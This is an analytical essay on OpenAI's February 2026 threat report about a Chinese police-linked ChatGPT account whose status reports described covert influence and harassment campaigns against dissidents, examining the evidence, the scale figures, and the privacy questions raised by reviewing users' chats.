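# OpenAI's February 2026 report on a Chinese police-linked ChatGPT account and the campaign against dissidents it described

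## The report of 25 February 2026 and the background needed to read it

On 25 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, disclosed that it had banned an account linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user had mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns, online and offline, against critics of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in China and abroad. The user had also asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT had refused. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement appeared to be running a large and sustained effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It based this conclusion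 on the contents of the account and on public posts that resembled what the user described.

### The document

OpenAI calls this kind of publication a threat report, a document in which an AI company describes misuse it has found and the accounts it has banned. The report is 35 pages long and has the subtitle "An update, February 2026". The web page that introduces it, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), has a slightly different title, so the report goes by two names.

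The series had begun two years earlier, on 14 February 2024, with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which covered five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to find the groups, which had mostly used its models for research, translation and simple coding. The series first covered political manipulation that May, in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, links to the company's earlier reports at the top, and the February 2026 report is seventh in that list. Some later reports have been much narrower. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June,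 covers two clusters of Chinese accounts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, covers a single operation.

The February report has seven case studies, most with joking titles. Two cover scams that very likely ran from Cambodia: a fake dating service for Indonesian men ("Date Bait") and a set of fake law firms that promised fraud victims their money back ("False Witness"). In "Silver Lining Playbook", users who were probably in China drafted emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting firm, much as a foreign intelligence service might make a first approach. Three more cover influence operations: "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina; "No Bell", which placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites; and "Fish Food", which supplied posts to the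 Russian network Rybar. The Chinese case is last, is titled with the user's own term, and takes up ten of the 35 pages.

### "An individual associated with"

OpenAI's description of the user is less specific than the one many readers saw in the news. Lyngaas called the user an official in the headline of CNN's *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* and a "Chinese law enforcement official" in the text. CyberScoop opened its story with the same words. Axios' headline, *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, named the institution instead of the person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) used OpenAI's phrase.

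An "associated" individual could well be a police officer, but the term would also fit a civilian employee or someone at a contractor, and OpenAI gave no name, rank, agency or province that would settle it. A contractor is plausible because OpenAI's June 2026 report described Chinese accounts whose operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, and who had also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. In support of the headline version, the February user wrote about their own unit and province, which suggests someone inside the work but doesn't establish who employed them.

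Lyngaas also wrote that the user treated ChatGPT "like a diary", a comparison that caught on. It is slightly inaccurate because these were office documents whose writing the user wanted to improve, not private records.

### The terms

A *covert influence operation*, which OpenAI often shortens to "covert IO", is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's definition includes hidden intentions as well as hidden identities. The content need not be false. Some of the Chinese accounts in the June 2026 report posted links to genuine news stories about American electricity prices, but this was an influence operation because the people posting pretended to be Americans.

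*Transnational repression* is a government's effort to silence or punish its critics who live in other countries. It need not involve public opinion, since it may be meant to frighten only one person. OpenAI filed the Chinese case under "Covert IO", but Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, told reporters, "This is what Chinese modern transnational repression looks like," according to Lyngaas. Each label fits only part of the case. A smear campaign against a Japanese politician is an influence operation, while a threat to a dissident in the United States is transnational repression. The status reports also described pressure on people inside China, which is domestic repression.

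*Open-source investigation* means checking a claim against publicly visible material such as posts, account creation dates and archived pages. How much it can establish depends on what the investigators start from. In the Rybar case, OpenAI had the exact comments that ChatGPT had written and could find the same sentences on X and Telegram. In the Chinese case, investigators had only the user's description of an activity and looked for public activity that resembled it. The posts they found did not appear to come from ChatGPT. Below, a *matched claim* is a statement by the user for which investigators found closely corresponding public activity. A match shows that something like the described activity took place, but it is weaker evidence of who did it. An *unchecked claim* is one that public material can neither confirm nor refute, either because a social media company holds the evidence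 or because the events happened offline. OpenAI acknowledged both obstacles and wrote that it could not prove or disprove everything the user had said.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can be downloaded so that people can run it on their own computers. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, are the examples in this case. When someone runs such a model locally, its developer cannot see how they use it. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company could examine what this user typed. However, OpenAI saw only the work done through ChatGPT, and the user's reports referred to other teams and other models.

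OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so it is odd that a Chinese police-linked user turned to ChatGPT at all. OpenAI explained in June 2026 that the users it had caught in China connected through VPNs, which disguise where a connection starts by routing it through another location. The "Silver Lining Playbook" accounts in the February report also used VPNs. OpenAI did not describe how the police-linked account connected.

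*Spamouflage* is a long-running network of fake accounts that mixes political posts supporting the Chinese government with spam, apparently as camouflage. In August 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The prompts from the user in the February report led OpenAI to a website that it had tied to the network in 2024.

### The Breakout Scale

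OpenAI rates most of the influence operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). Nimmo devised it before joining the company. He had earlier co-founded a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and then led investigations at the analysis firm Graphika and threat intelligence at Meta, according to his speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

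*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes assessing influence operations by how far their content spreads from the place where the operators planted it. Outsiders can observe that spread, but they rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve and can hardly ever measure whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo's example is a pair of rival rallies that a Russian troll farm covertly organised in Houston in May 2016, one against an Islamic centre and one in its defence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. Outsiders could not tell whether the trolls were pleased with the turnout or disappointed by the calm.

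| Category | How far the content gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Chinese network that attacked US tariffs and technology policy (June 2026) |
| 2 | New communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | Spamouflage, as of 2020 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" (both low end) |
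| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | One of two operations, Russian and Iranian, that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian military intelligence's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and Nimmo specified that it measures potential impact. High ratings have been rare in OpenAI's reports. None of the five operations in May 2024 scored above 2. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the two operations from October 2026, rated 4 and 5, were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact.

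OpenAI rated the three other influence operations in the February report but not the Chinese case, and it did not explain the omission. A likely reason is that the scale suits only part of the case. It could be used to rate the posts against Takaichi, which hardly anyone saw. It is of little use for a campaign to make one dissident stop posting, because such a campaign can succeed without reaching a wider audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a broader criticism along these lines, that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but is limited for others.

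In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, published in OpenAI's newsletter on the same day as the report, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, conceded that engagement had been limited. She argued for judging the campaign instead by its "institutional capacity", meaning a standing organisation with provincial teams and hundreds of operators. For this kind of campaign, that is probably a better measure than views, but it lacks the main advantage of Nimmo's scale, which is that anyone can check the inputs, because views and reposts are public. The evidence for the organisation's size comes almost entirely from what one user wrote in documents meant to report on the work.

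### Dates

The report gives few dates for the account itself. These are the ones that matter for what follows:

- **Mid-October 2025.** The user asks ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, who is not yet prime minister. ChatGPT refuses.
- **End of October 2025.** With Takaichi now taking office, the user comes back with a status report to polish. It describes what is clearly the same campaign, already under way.
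- **28–30 November 2025.** OpenAI's investigators record the state of public accounts and posts that correspond to the user's descriptions.
- **25 February 2026.** OpenAI publishes the report.

OpenAI did not say when the user opened the account or when the company closed it. The activity described in the status reports is much older than the October exchanges, and some of the posts that investigators matched to it date from 2023. Nearly three months passed between the November checks and publication, so OpenAI's statements that certain dissidents' accounts on X were still active, and that X had restricted one of them, describe the situation at the end of November.

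## What the user wrote, and how OpenAI worked from it

Nearly everything new in this case comes from text that someone typed or pasted into one ChatGPT account. A small part was a direct request to improve the plan against Takaichi. The rest was mostly office paperwork: periodic updates, at least one monthly report, a report the user wanted help drafting, and a passage quoting a Chinese security official.

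The plan is good evidence of what the user wanted to do, and a status report is good evidence of what the user was willing to tell a reader inside the organisation. Neither proves that the events described took place, so OpenAI's investigators looked for public traces of them.

### From a pasted report to a public post

OpenAI published no protocol for this work, but the order of the steps is clear enough from the case study:

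1. The user pastes a status report into ChatGPT and asks for better wording. OpenAI now holds a copy.
2. Investigators pick out details that someone could look up, such as a hashtag, the name of a website, a target's account name, or a tactic that leaves an unusual product behind.
3. They search for those details on public platforms. Some of this was plain manual work, such as typing a dissident's name into the search box on Bluesky, a social network similar to X.
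4. They compare what they find with what the user wrote, looking at wording, names and dates. For Bluesky accounts they took the creation dates from a free online tool.
5. They judge how much support the resemblance gives to the user's claim.

One example goes through all five steps. The user claimed that "cyber special operations" teams had built a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. The user called the site a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI found that exact, unusual phrase in the calligraphy of the logo on revealscum.com, which it had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024.

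The match makes it very likely that the user was writing about a real website, but it doesn't identify who built the site. For that, OpenAI relies on the earlier attributions of Spamouflage. Because OpenAI had already exposed the site publicly, the user could also have read about it without having any connection to it. That seems far-fetched for somebody tidying up work reports, but the match alone can't rule it out.

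How strongly a matching post supports the user's claim depends mostly on how rare the matching detail is, because a rare detail is less likely to turn up if the claim is false. Fake accounts insult prominent Chinese dissidents all the time, so an insulting reply is nearly as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true, and finding one proves almost nothing. The anti-Takaichi hashtag is much stronger evidence. Investigators found only a handful of uses, by accounts whose creation dates clustered around the weeks in question, so an outsider is unlikely to have come across it.

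The user's reports attributed two campaigns to one organisation, and the investigators also found a link between them that did not depend on the user's word. A single X account had posted the hashtag in November 2025 and, ten months earlier, had attacked a dissident and a human-rights group that the user also named as targets.

The main weakness of the method is that the investigators knew what they were looking for and published their successes. OpenAI describes about seven episodes for which it found corresponding public activity, while the user mentioned more than 100 tactics. Episodes and tactics are different units, so a ratio between them would mean little. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not connect many of the tactics to anything visible, but it doesn't report how many searches found nothing when there should have been something to find. Such a failure would suggest either that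 the user had padded their report or that a platform had already deleted the posts.

### Grading the claims

OpenAI did not label the user's claims by strength. It signalled the differences through phrases such as "closely resemble" and "align with public reporting". The second phrase points to a grade between matched and unchecked claims:

| Grade | What investigators had besides the user's word | Example | What stays open |
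|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Public posts, accounts or sites that fit the description closely | The "pro-Japan exhibition hall" website | Who was behind it |
| Consistent with earlier reporting | Court filings or news reports of the same tactic elsewhere | Hacking dissidents' livestreams | Whether the people in these reports did it too |
| Unchecked | Nothing | Trials of DeepSeek and other open-weight models in the user's province | Whether it happened at all |

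The middle grade supports a claim without confirming its details. In 2023, American prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of hacking into livestreams, which makes the user's claim plausible but does not verify any particular attack the user described.

Investigators could match only part of many claims to public evidence. The user claimed, for instance, that thousands of complaints had led X to restrict a dissident's account. The restriction was publicly visible, but only X knows whether the complaints arrived or made any difference. As for the fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, a 2023 news report confirms that such notices spread, but not who made them. OpenAI wrote that it could not directly attribute the X account that posted one of them.

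Some press coverage was less cautious. Lyngaas wrote that investigators had matched the user's descriptions with "real-world online activity and impact". They did match activity, but the evidence of impact is much thinner. Bloomberg stayed closer to the evidence by presenting the large campaign as OpenAI's interpretation of what it had gathered.

### How far to trust an internal report

The best argument for believing the status reports is that the user apparently never meant outsiders to read them. The user only wanted cleaner prose, whereas press releases and deliberate leaks are meant to persuade the public. A hoaxer could have taken some of the older episodes from news coverage, but would also have needed to plant an obscure hashtag or learn of it within days of its appearance. It is also hard to see what a hoaxer would have gained.

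A subordinate who reports to a superior on a campaign wants it to look busy and successful, and the superior may want the same when reporting to the next level. Exaggeration can enter at any level. Operators count their own posts, a unit adds up the counts, and the person who writes the summary may sincerely believe the total. The figures for staff and accounts may therefore be exaggerated, and so may the claims that dissidents lost followers or stopped posting.

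OpenAI has the same difficulty with criminals. It estimated that the fake dating service in the February report was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but warned that its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, which it could not independently verify. Scam workers also write reports for supervisors. In the fake law firm case, there was at least a public FBI alert to compare with what the scammers had typed.

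Some of the Chinese status reports include results that reflect poorly on the operation. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days of the Takaichi campaign. According to another update, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3 per cent) received over 300 shares or comments. The security official whom the user quoted conceded that an attempt to use forged court papers to get a platform to remove content was unfinished.

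These admissions make the reports more believable, and they fit the low engagement OpenAI itself observed. But the official also said the unfinished attempt had shown potential, and heavy account losses can excuse a poor result or support a request for more resources. OpenAI's paraphrase leaves unclear whether the user offered the figure of 150 posts as an admission or as a list of successes.

The reports are probably good evidence of what kinds of work the unit did and whom it targeted. The totals are less reliable, and the claimed effects on dissidents even less so, unless outside evidence supports them.

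Researchers have used an influence operation's own documents before. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, by Pamment and Tsurtsumia of Lund University in Sweden, used leaked files to assess the capabilities of the Social Design Agency, one of the main actors behind the Russian influence campaign Doppelganger. Both researchers were independent of the agency and of whoever leaked its files. In the Chinese case, the only people known to have read the documents work for OpenAI, which published the conclusions.

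### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not disclose the user's name, agency or province, the number of prompts, how it found the account, its basis for linking the user to law enforcement, or the text of the reports.

The February report's most important omission is its basis for linking the account to Chinese police. When OpenAI described two other groups of Chinese accounts in June 2026, it explained its reasoning about one of them in some detail. Users in that group had asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and incidents involving police, and one had called its own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform in coordination. OpenAI concluded that the wording was consistent with people associated with China's public security system, but that it could not establish precisely which institution they belonged to. The February report made a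 firmer claim without listing any indicators.

OpenAI may have had better evidence in February, such as account details or an explicit remark about the user's job. But the link to the police could also rest mainly on the contents of the status reports. OpenAI would then risk circular reasoning, trusting the reports because someone close to the police wrote them, and concluding that the writer was close to the police because of what the reports say. Readers can't tell which kind of evidence OpenAI relied on.

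OpenAI paraphrased the Chinese reports and gave a few of their original terms, but it could have published some of the text. Elsewhere in the same document, it printed a translated excerpt from a scam gang's status report with the sensitive parts blacked out. There are good reasons to withhold more of the Chinese reports, since excerpts might expose victims or help Chinese authorities identify and punish the user. OpenAI did not say whether either reason influenced its decision.

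What first drew attention to the account is also unknown. It could have been an automated alert, a tip from another company or a lead from an earlier investigation. OpenAI was a little more open in August 2026 about a Russian campaign, saying that its inquiry had begun with AI-generated social media posts and widened from there.

CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* noted that there is evidence of only one account. OpenAI refers throughout to one individual, but colleagues can share a login, and OpenAI did not explain how it had ruled that out. If several people used the account, the mixture of planning, monthly totals and quotations from an official would be less surprising, and the popular image of a single indiscreet official would be wrong.

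No outside body is known to have examined the logs, so readers depend on OpenAI for what the user wrote. Anyone can check the public posts that OpenAI compared with the logs, unless platforms have removed them.

### Reading users' conversations

This evidence exists because OpenAI looked at what the user typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in May, allows the company to monitor any user-submitted content to prevent misuse, and to keep data from banned accounts. OpenAI may also share information with government authorities and "industry peers" if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law. This version of the policy is later than the February report, so the terms that applied to the police-linked user may have been different.

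On its help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, OpenAI says that authorised staff and outside contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide customer support, handle legal matters or improve the models. Users can opt out of model improvement but not of abuse investigations. OpenAI says it logs all such access.

OpenAI has explained the process most fully for threats of violence. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag suspicious activity and trained reviewers read it in context. The reviewers can pass the case on for deeper investigation or ban the user, who may appeal. The company notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It is unknown whether OpenAI found the police-linked account this way.

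OpenAI can volunteer information on its own judgement, but American authorities that request the content of chats need a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. This is the policy that OpenAI (2026) put into force on 1 January. OpenAI normally tells the user before it hands over anything in response to such a request.

OpenAI often uses the voluntary route. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a figure it gave while announcing measures against violence. By comparison, governments made 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. That was up from 75 in the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. The February case study does not mention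 whether OpenAI passed its findings about the Chinese account to any police force or warned the dissidents the user had named.

The privacy objection is that OpenAI can't find an account like this one without scanning a great many innocent ones. People use ChatGPT for medical worries, legal trouble and confessions, and many don't expect a person to read what they write. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and that most users probably did not realise this. Those contractors rate answers to improve the model and do not investigate abuse. They don't see usernames, although OpenAI conceded that sensitive details can still reach them.

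Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users responded with a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about how private their chats were. The company may have a separate problem in Europe. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting people's data is responsible for informing them.

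An exile or journalist who pasted a leaked police report into ChatGPT for translation would give OpenAI almost the same text as the police-linked user did, and reviewers would have to tell the two apart from context. OpenAI could also expose a dissident's chats, as it exposed this user's. Its own policy on government requests requires disclosures to be consistent with international human rights norms, but it can change that policy.

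An attack on a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 illustrated the argument for reading users' chats. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the 18-year-old attacker's account the previous June, and human reviewers had looked at it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 26 February, the day after the threat report came out, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that under its revised criteria the company would now refer such an account to the police. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in April, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported. By September, according to The New York Times (2026), survivors had filed 30 new lawsuits contending that OpenAI should have notified the police, in addition to seven that victims' families had brought in April.

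OpenAI seems to have had a strong case for reading the police-linked account's chats. The user described the harassment of people who had no other way of learning about it, and asked for help with a new campaign. That doesn't justify every kind of review OpenAI carries out, least of all the routine reading of chats by reviewers users don't know about.

Publishing the logs would let outsiders test OpenAI's conclusions, but it would expose the user and perhaps the victims. An independent reviewer could read the logs in confidence and report on whether OpenAI paraphrased them fairly and whether the evidence supports the link to law enforcement. OpenAI has not said that it offered anyone such access.

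## Size, organization and reach by the user's own count

Every published figure for the size of the cyber special operations comes from the user's reports, as OpenAI paraphrased them. OpenAI also summed up the scale in its own, vaguer words, and the two versions don't quite agree:

| | The user's reports | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 operators in the user's province, equivalent teams in others | "At least hundreds" |
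| Accounts | Thousands, many of them fake or under the operation's direction | "Thousands of fake accounts" |
| Platforms | Over 300 foreign ones, plus Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat; the user's unit posted on over 200 Western ones | "Scores" |
| Posts | Millions on Chinese networks, tens of thousands on foreign ones; over 50,000 on Western platforms by the user's unit | No total |
| Tactics | Over 100, mentioned at different times | "Dozens" |

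The figure of 300 operators comes from a report that the user wanted help drafting, so the number may have changed before anyone sent the report. It is also unclear whether the operators did this work full-time. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese companies that monitor and manipulate public opinion for the authorities, notes that much organised commenting in China relies on government employees and volunteers. The Communist Youth League alone has a part-time network of 20 million. Some of the 300 could equally be contractors.

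OpenAI's estimate of "at least hundreds" is a cautious inference from the team of 300 and the user's references to teams elsewhere. If each of mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions had a team of 300, the total would be 9,300, but OpenAI did not say how many provinces the user mentioned or how large their teams were.

OpenAI was less careful about the accounts, calling all of the thousands fake in its summary when the user's description could include real people who posted under instruction. A total in the thousands is plausible because Thomas (2024), in *How a Chinese Influence Operation Is Targeting Pro-Trump Communities Online*, put Spamouflage alone at thousands of accounts, possibly tens of thousands, after tracking it since 2019.

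The platform counts can all be true, since 200 refers to one unit on Western sites and 300 to the operations as a whole on foreign sites. "Scores" is less precise, as is "dozens", which Baker used in OpenAI's newsletter. There are fewer than 300 well-known social networks, so the user was probably counting small forums and blogs too. Thomas found Spamouflage posts on cooking blogs and travel websites.

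The post totals are harder to reconcile. If the operations as a whole produced only tens of thousands of posts on foreign platforms, the user's unit, with over 50,000, must have written more than half of them. That would be odd if other provinces had equivalent teams. The figures may cover different periods, which OpenAI did not give, or the supposed overall total may also describe just one province, in which case the national total would be much larger.

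It is also impossible to tell whether 50,000 posts is a lot without knowing the period they cover. The instructions for "Trolling Stone", an operation in Argentina that OpenAI exposed in the same report, required each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, 100 accounts would take 25 days to publish 50,000 posts.

If the user's totals are roughly right, most of the posting was domestic. There were millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands abroad, a ratio of at least 20 to 1. Even the domestic total is small compared with an estimate, cited in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year.

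Some readers merged the figures. Taiwan News combined the 300 foreign platforms, the millions of posts and the hundreds of operators in one sentence, which makes the foreign campaign look far bigger than the user claimed. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a response supporting overseas dissidents, says the 300 operators in one province used thousands of fake accounts, but OpenAI did not tie the accounts to that province.

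### How the work was divided

The user's reports describe work that included analysing and profiling targets, posting and amplifying content, working with online influencers, censoring unfavourable comments, and shaping the flow of information internationally. The account itself shows that the work also included reporting to superiors. The user also mentioned that the teams used AI, mostly models they ran locally, for tasks ranging from monitoring to paperwork.

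OpenAI did not say whether different people handled these jobs. The user did at least two of them, first trying to plan the campaign against Takaichi and then editing a report on its progress.

An office can manage this sort of work with commercial software. Ohlberg describes a Beijing company's "Army Dog" system, which lets managers assign tasks to commentators, distribute talking points, coordinate when and where comments appear, and track the results across several sites. Evaluating commentators' performance is one of a competing product's three main features. There is no evidence that the user's unit had either product. If it had something similar, its post totals may be fairly accurate, because the software would have counted the posts.

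Chinese authorities can censor comments at home but, as Ohlberg points out, generally not abroad. The user's teams tried to make foreign platforms censor for them through *abusive reporting*, or filing false complaints about an account so that a platform restricts or removes it. Baker called this "the weaponization of platform governance" and distinguished it from persuasion in the traditional sense.

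### The tactics

OpenAI did not publish the list of more than 100 tactics, but it named the broad themes and gave examples. It did not say which example went with which theme, though most are easy to place:

- **Manipulating narratives:** spreading negative stories and false claims about the party's opponents.
- **Amplifying or suppressing content:** using fake accounts to spread posts, and flooding critical conversations with praise for the party or with irrelevant material.
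- **Attacking the legitimacy of critics:** smearing dissidents and stoking tensions among them.
- **Social and psychological pressure:** trolling dissidents, targeting their mental health and going after their families.
- **Exploiting platforms:** abusive reporting, sometimes with fabricated evidence.

The updates also mentioned hacking livestreams and setting up websites and forums outside China. Infiltrating Western platforms came up only as a possibility.

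OpenAI did not explain why it wrote "dozens" of tactics in some places and "over 100" in others. It may have meant to separate tactics the teams had used from those the user only listed. The number is a poor guide to the campaign's size because it depends on how finely the tactics are divided. Creating a fake account, posting an insult from it and reposting the insult from a second account could be counted as one tactic or three.

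### Reach on Western platforms

The user said the unit had made at least 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which at most 150 received over 300 shares or comments. That proportion, at most 0.3 per cent, is the only overall measure of reach.

Most posts by ordinary people also get fewer than 300 shares or comments, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that the unit did worse than genuine users. It also doesn't show how far the remaining posts fell short of 300, although the posts against Takaichi that OpenAI found typically had no shares.

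Google had better data on Dragonbridge, an earlier Chinese campaign also known as Spamouflage, because it owns the platforms in question. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operations may lack critical element* reports that Google found few views on most of the network's content, even though views are much easier to get than shares. Nearly 95 per cent of the network's posts on Google's blogging service had 10 views or fewer, and more than 80 per cent of its YouTube videos had under 100.

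The user's successful posts may not have reached many real people either. An operation with thousands of accounts can supply 300 comments itself. When OpenAI exposed a Chinese operation called "Sneer Review" in June 2025, it found that the network had written many of the comments on its own posts, and advised treating all the engagement figures with caution. In another Chinese case that October, "Nine emdash Line", OpenAI said the only replies or reposts often came from the operators' own accounts. The user's figure doesn't show how many comments came from colleagues or from people complaining about the posts.

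However, a few posts can account for nearly all of an operation's reach. Thomas found a handful of Spamouflage accounts that had begun to pose as Trump supporters and were attracting hundreds or thousands of likes and shares, apparently from real users. The American radio host Alex Jones shared material from one of them in a post that drew more than 364,000 views. The percentage would be the same even if one of the user's 150 posts had done as well.

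The percentage also leaves out much of the work the user described. False complaints and visits to people's families are not posts, and an abusive reply to a dissident can work even if only the dissident reads it.

### Capacity or volume

Nimmo told reporters that the operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios. He also called the effort "industrialized". His descriptions fit Baker's case for judging the effort by institutional capacity instead of views.

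The less alarming interpretation is that a large bureaucracy was producing volume for its superiors. Thomas suggested this about Spamouflage in May 2024, nearly two years before the ChatGPT case became public. The posts were so clumsy that their makers didn't seem to care whether anyone noticed them, which would fit bored junior employees or contractors whose bosses measured output. Thomas inferred this from the posts, without internal documents.

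By Ohlberg's account, Chinese officials' careers suffer when public criticism gets out of hand, and a 2016 central government directive made units at all levels responsible for responding to it promptly. Even authorities in minor cities with little international exposure now want suppliers who can control thousands of fake accounts. Officials therefore have reason to show activity on foreign platforms whether or not foreigners pay attention.

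The user's reports don't fit either interpretation perfectly. They include a count of posts with over 300 shares or comments, which a unit interested only in volume would have had no reason to make, so someone apparently cared about results. But the threshold could have been just another target, and the operation's own accounts could have supplied some of the shares and comments.

Internal paperwork can be accurate about procedure even if the people writing it want to impress their bosses. The operators of "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their work, and GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the steps described in the review. This supports Baker's claim that the work is organised and routine, but it doesn't show that the work succeeds.

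The evidence better supports the volume interpretation for propaganda aimed at foreign audiences. Google's figures and the user's 0.3 per cent figure both support it. Most posts from the two groups of Chinese accounts that OpenAI described in June 2026 also got little or no observable engagement. OpenAI again argued that the significance lay in something other than engagement, this time in what the accounts revealed about the operators' intentions.

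Harassment is different because volume itself can do the damage. A bored employee can file a false complaint as easily as a keen one, and a hundred irrelevant replies can bury a conversation even if nobody likes any of them. Baker's argument is much stronger here, but a bureaucracy that inflated its output would probably have inflated its staff and account numbers too.

Better evidence about how superiors judged the work would help settle this. If the status reports mostly contain post counts, that favours the volume interpretation. If they track individual targets over time and record which tactics the teams dropped for not working, the unit was trying to be effective. OpenAI has the reports and could describe the measures they use without identifying the user or the victims.

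Social media companies could test the claims about size and effect. Thomas notes that they may be the only ones able to identify well-disguised accounts, for example through IP addresses, which show where a connection comes from. They also know how many complaints they received about a dissident and whether those complaints led to a restriction. Outsiders could check whether the dissidents the user named lost more followers or posted less after the dates in the reports than similar dissidents the user did not name. Contracts and budgets would help check the number of staff, but a large budget is compatible with both interpretations.

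## Harassment of named dissidents that could be traced online

The user's reports named some of the targets, so investigators could search for matching activity online. OpenAI found public activity resembling the claims about four dissidents (Jie Lijian, Wang Dan, Hui Bo and Li Ying) and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. It also traced a website aimed at more than 20 dissidents. Most of the claim about another target, an X account that supports Taiwan, remains unchecked. Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders had described their harassment long before OpenAI published its report, so their accounts are independent of the user's.

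### Revealscum.com

The strongest match is revealscum.com, the website with personal information about dissidents that calls itself a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". According to OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), accounts connected with the Spamouflage network had used OpenAI's models to debug the site, which nobody had publicly reported before. Someone who debugs a website usually helps run it, so OpenAI could tie the site to Spamouflage without relying on its appearance.

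OpenAI is the only source for that link and for the user's claim that "cyber special operations" teams built the site, but Meta had separately attributed Spamouflage itself.

OpenAI did not name the people whose details appeared on the site. It is therefore unclear whether they include any of the dissidents below.

### Jie Lijian

Jie Lijian moved from China to California before the pandemic and regularly joins protests against the Chinese government. According to the user, operators faked an obituary for Jie and photographs of a gravestone, then posted them online in bulk.

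OpenAI compared this with an October 2023 report by the Chinese service of Voice of America, the US-funded broadcaster. That report found that false notices of Jie's death, including obituaries, memorial photographs and pictures of gravestones, had spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI also found an X account called the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", created in July 2023. It posted an obituary on 24 August and made its last post in April 2024.

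Very few harassment campaigns include a gravestone for a living person, so the user was almost certainly describing this one. It is less certain that the user's colleagues carried it out. OpenAI emphasized the timing, but the matching dates come from the X account and Voice of America, and OpenAI did not report that the user gave a date. The Voice of America article was also public, so an official who wanted to take credit for the episode could have read about it there. The X account existed a month before the obituary, which may point to preparation, but X users can also rename old accounts.

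Jie has also described a car crash in Utah in late May 2026. The exiled activist Chen Guangcheng relayed his account on the Center for Human Rights' podcast *The Barefoot Lawyer Reports on China* (2026). Jie was driving home from a protest in New York against a visit by Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, when a black SUV hit his car and sent it off the road. He hurt his arm and ribs and couldn't give the police a licence number. Afterwards a cousin phoned from China to tell him he wasn't safe in the United States, and Jie thought he could hear someone telling the cousin what to say.

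Chinascope's *Rights Activist in California Received Threats to His Life* describes an earlier collision, in which a car knocked Jie off his bicycle in the run-up to the Beijing Winter Olympics. A few days before, Jie had noticed strangers photographing and watching demonstrations he attended.

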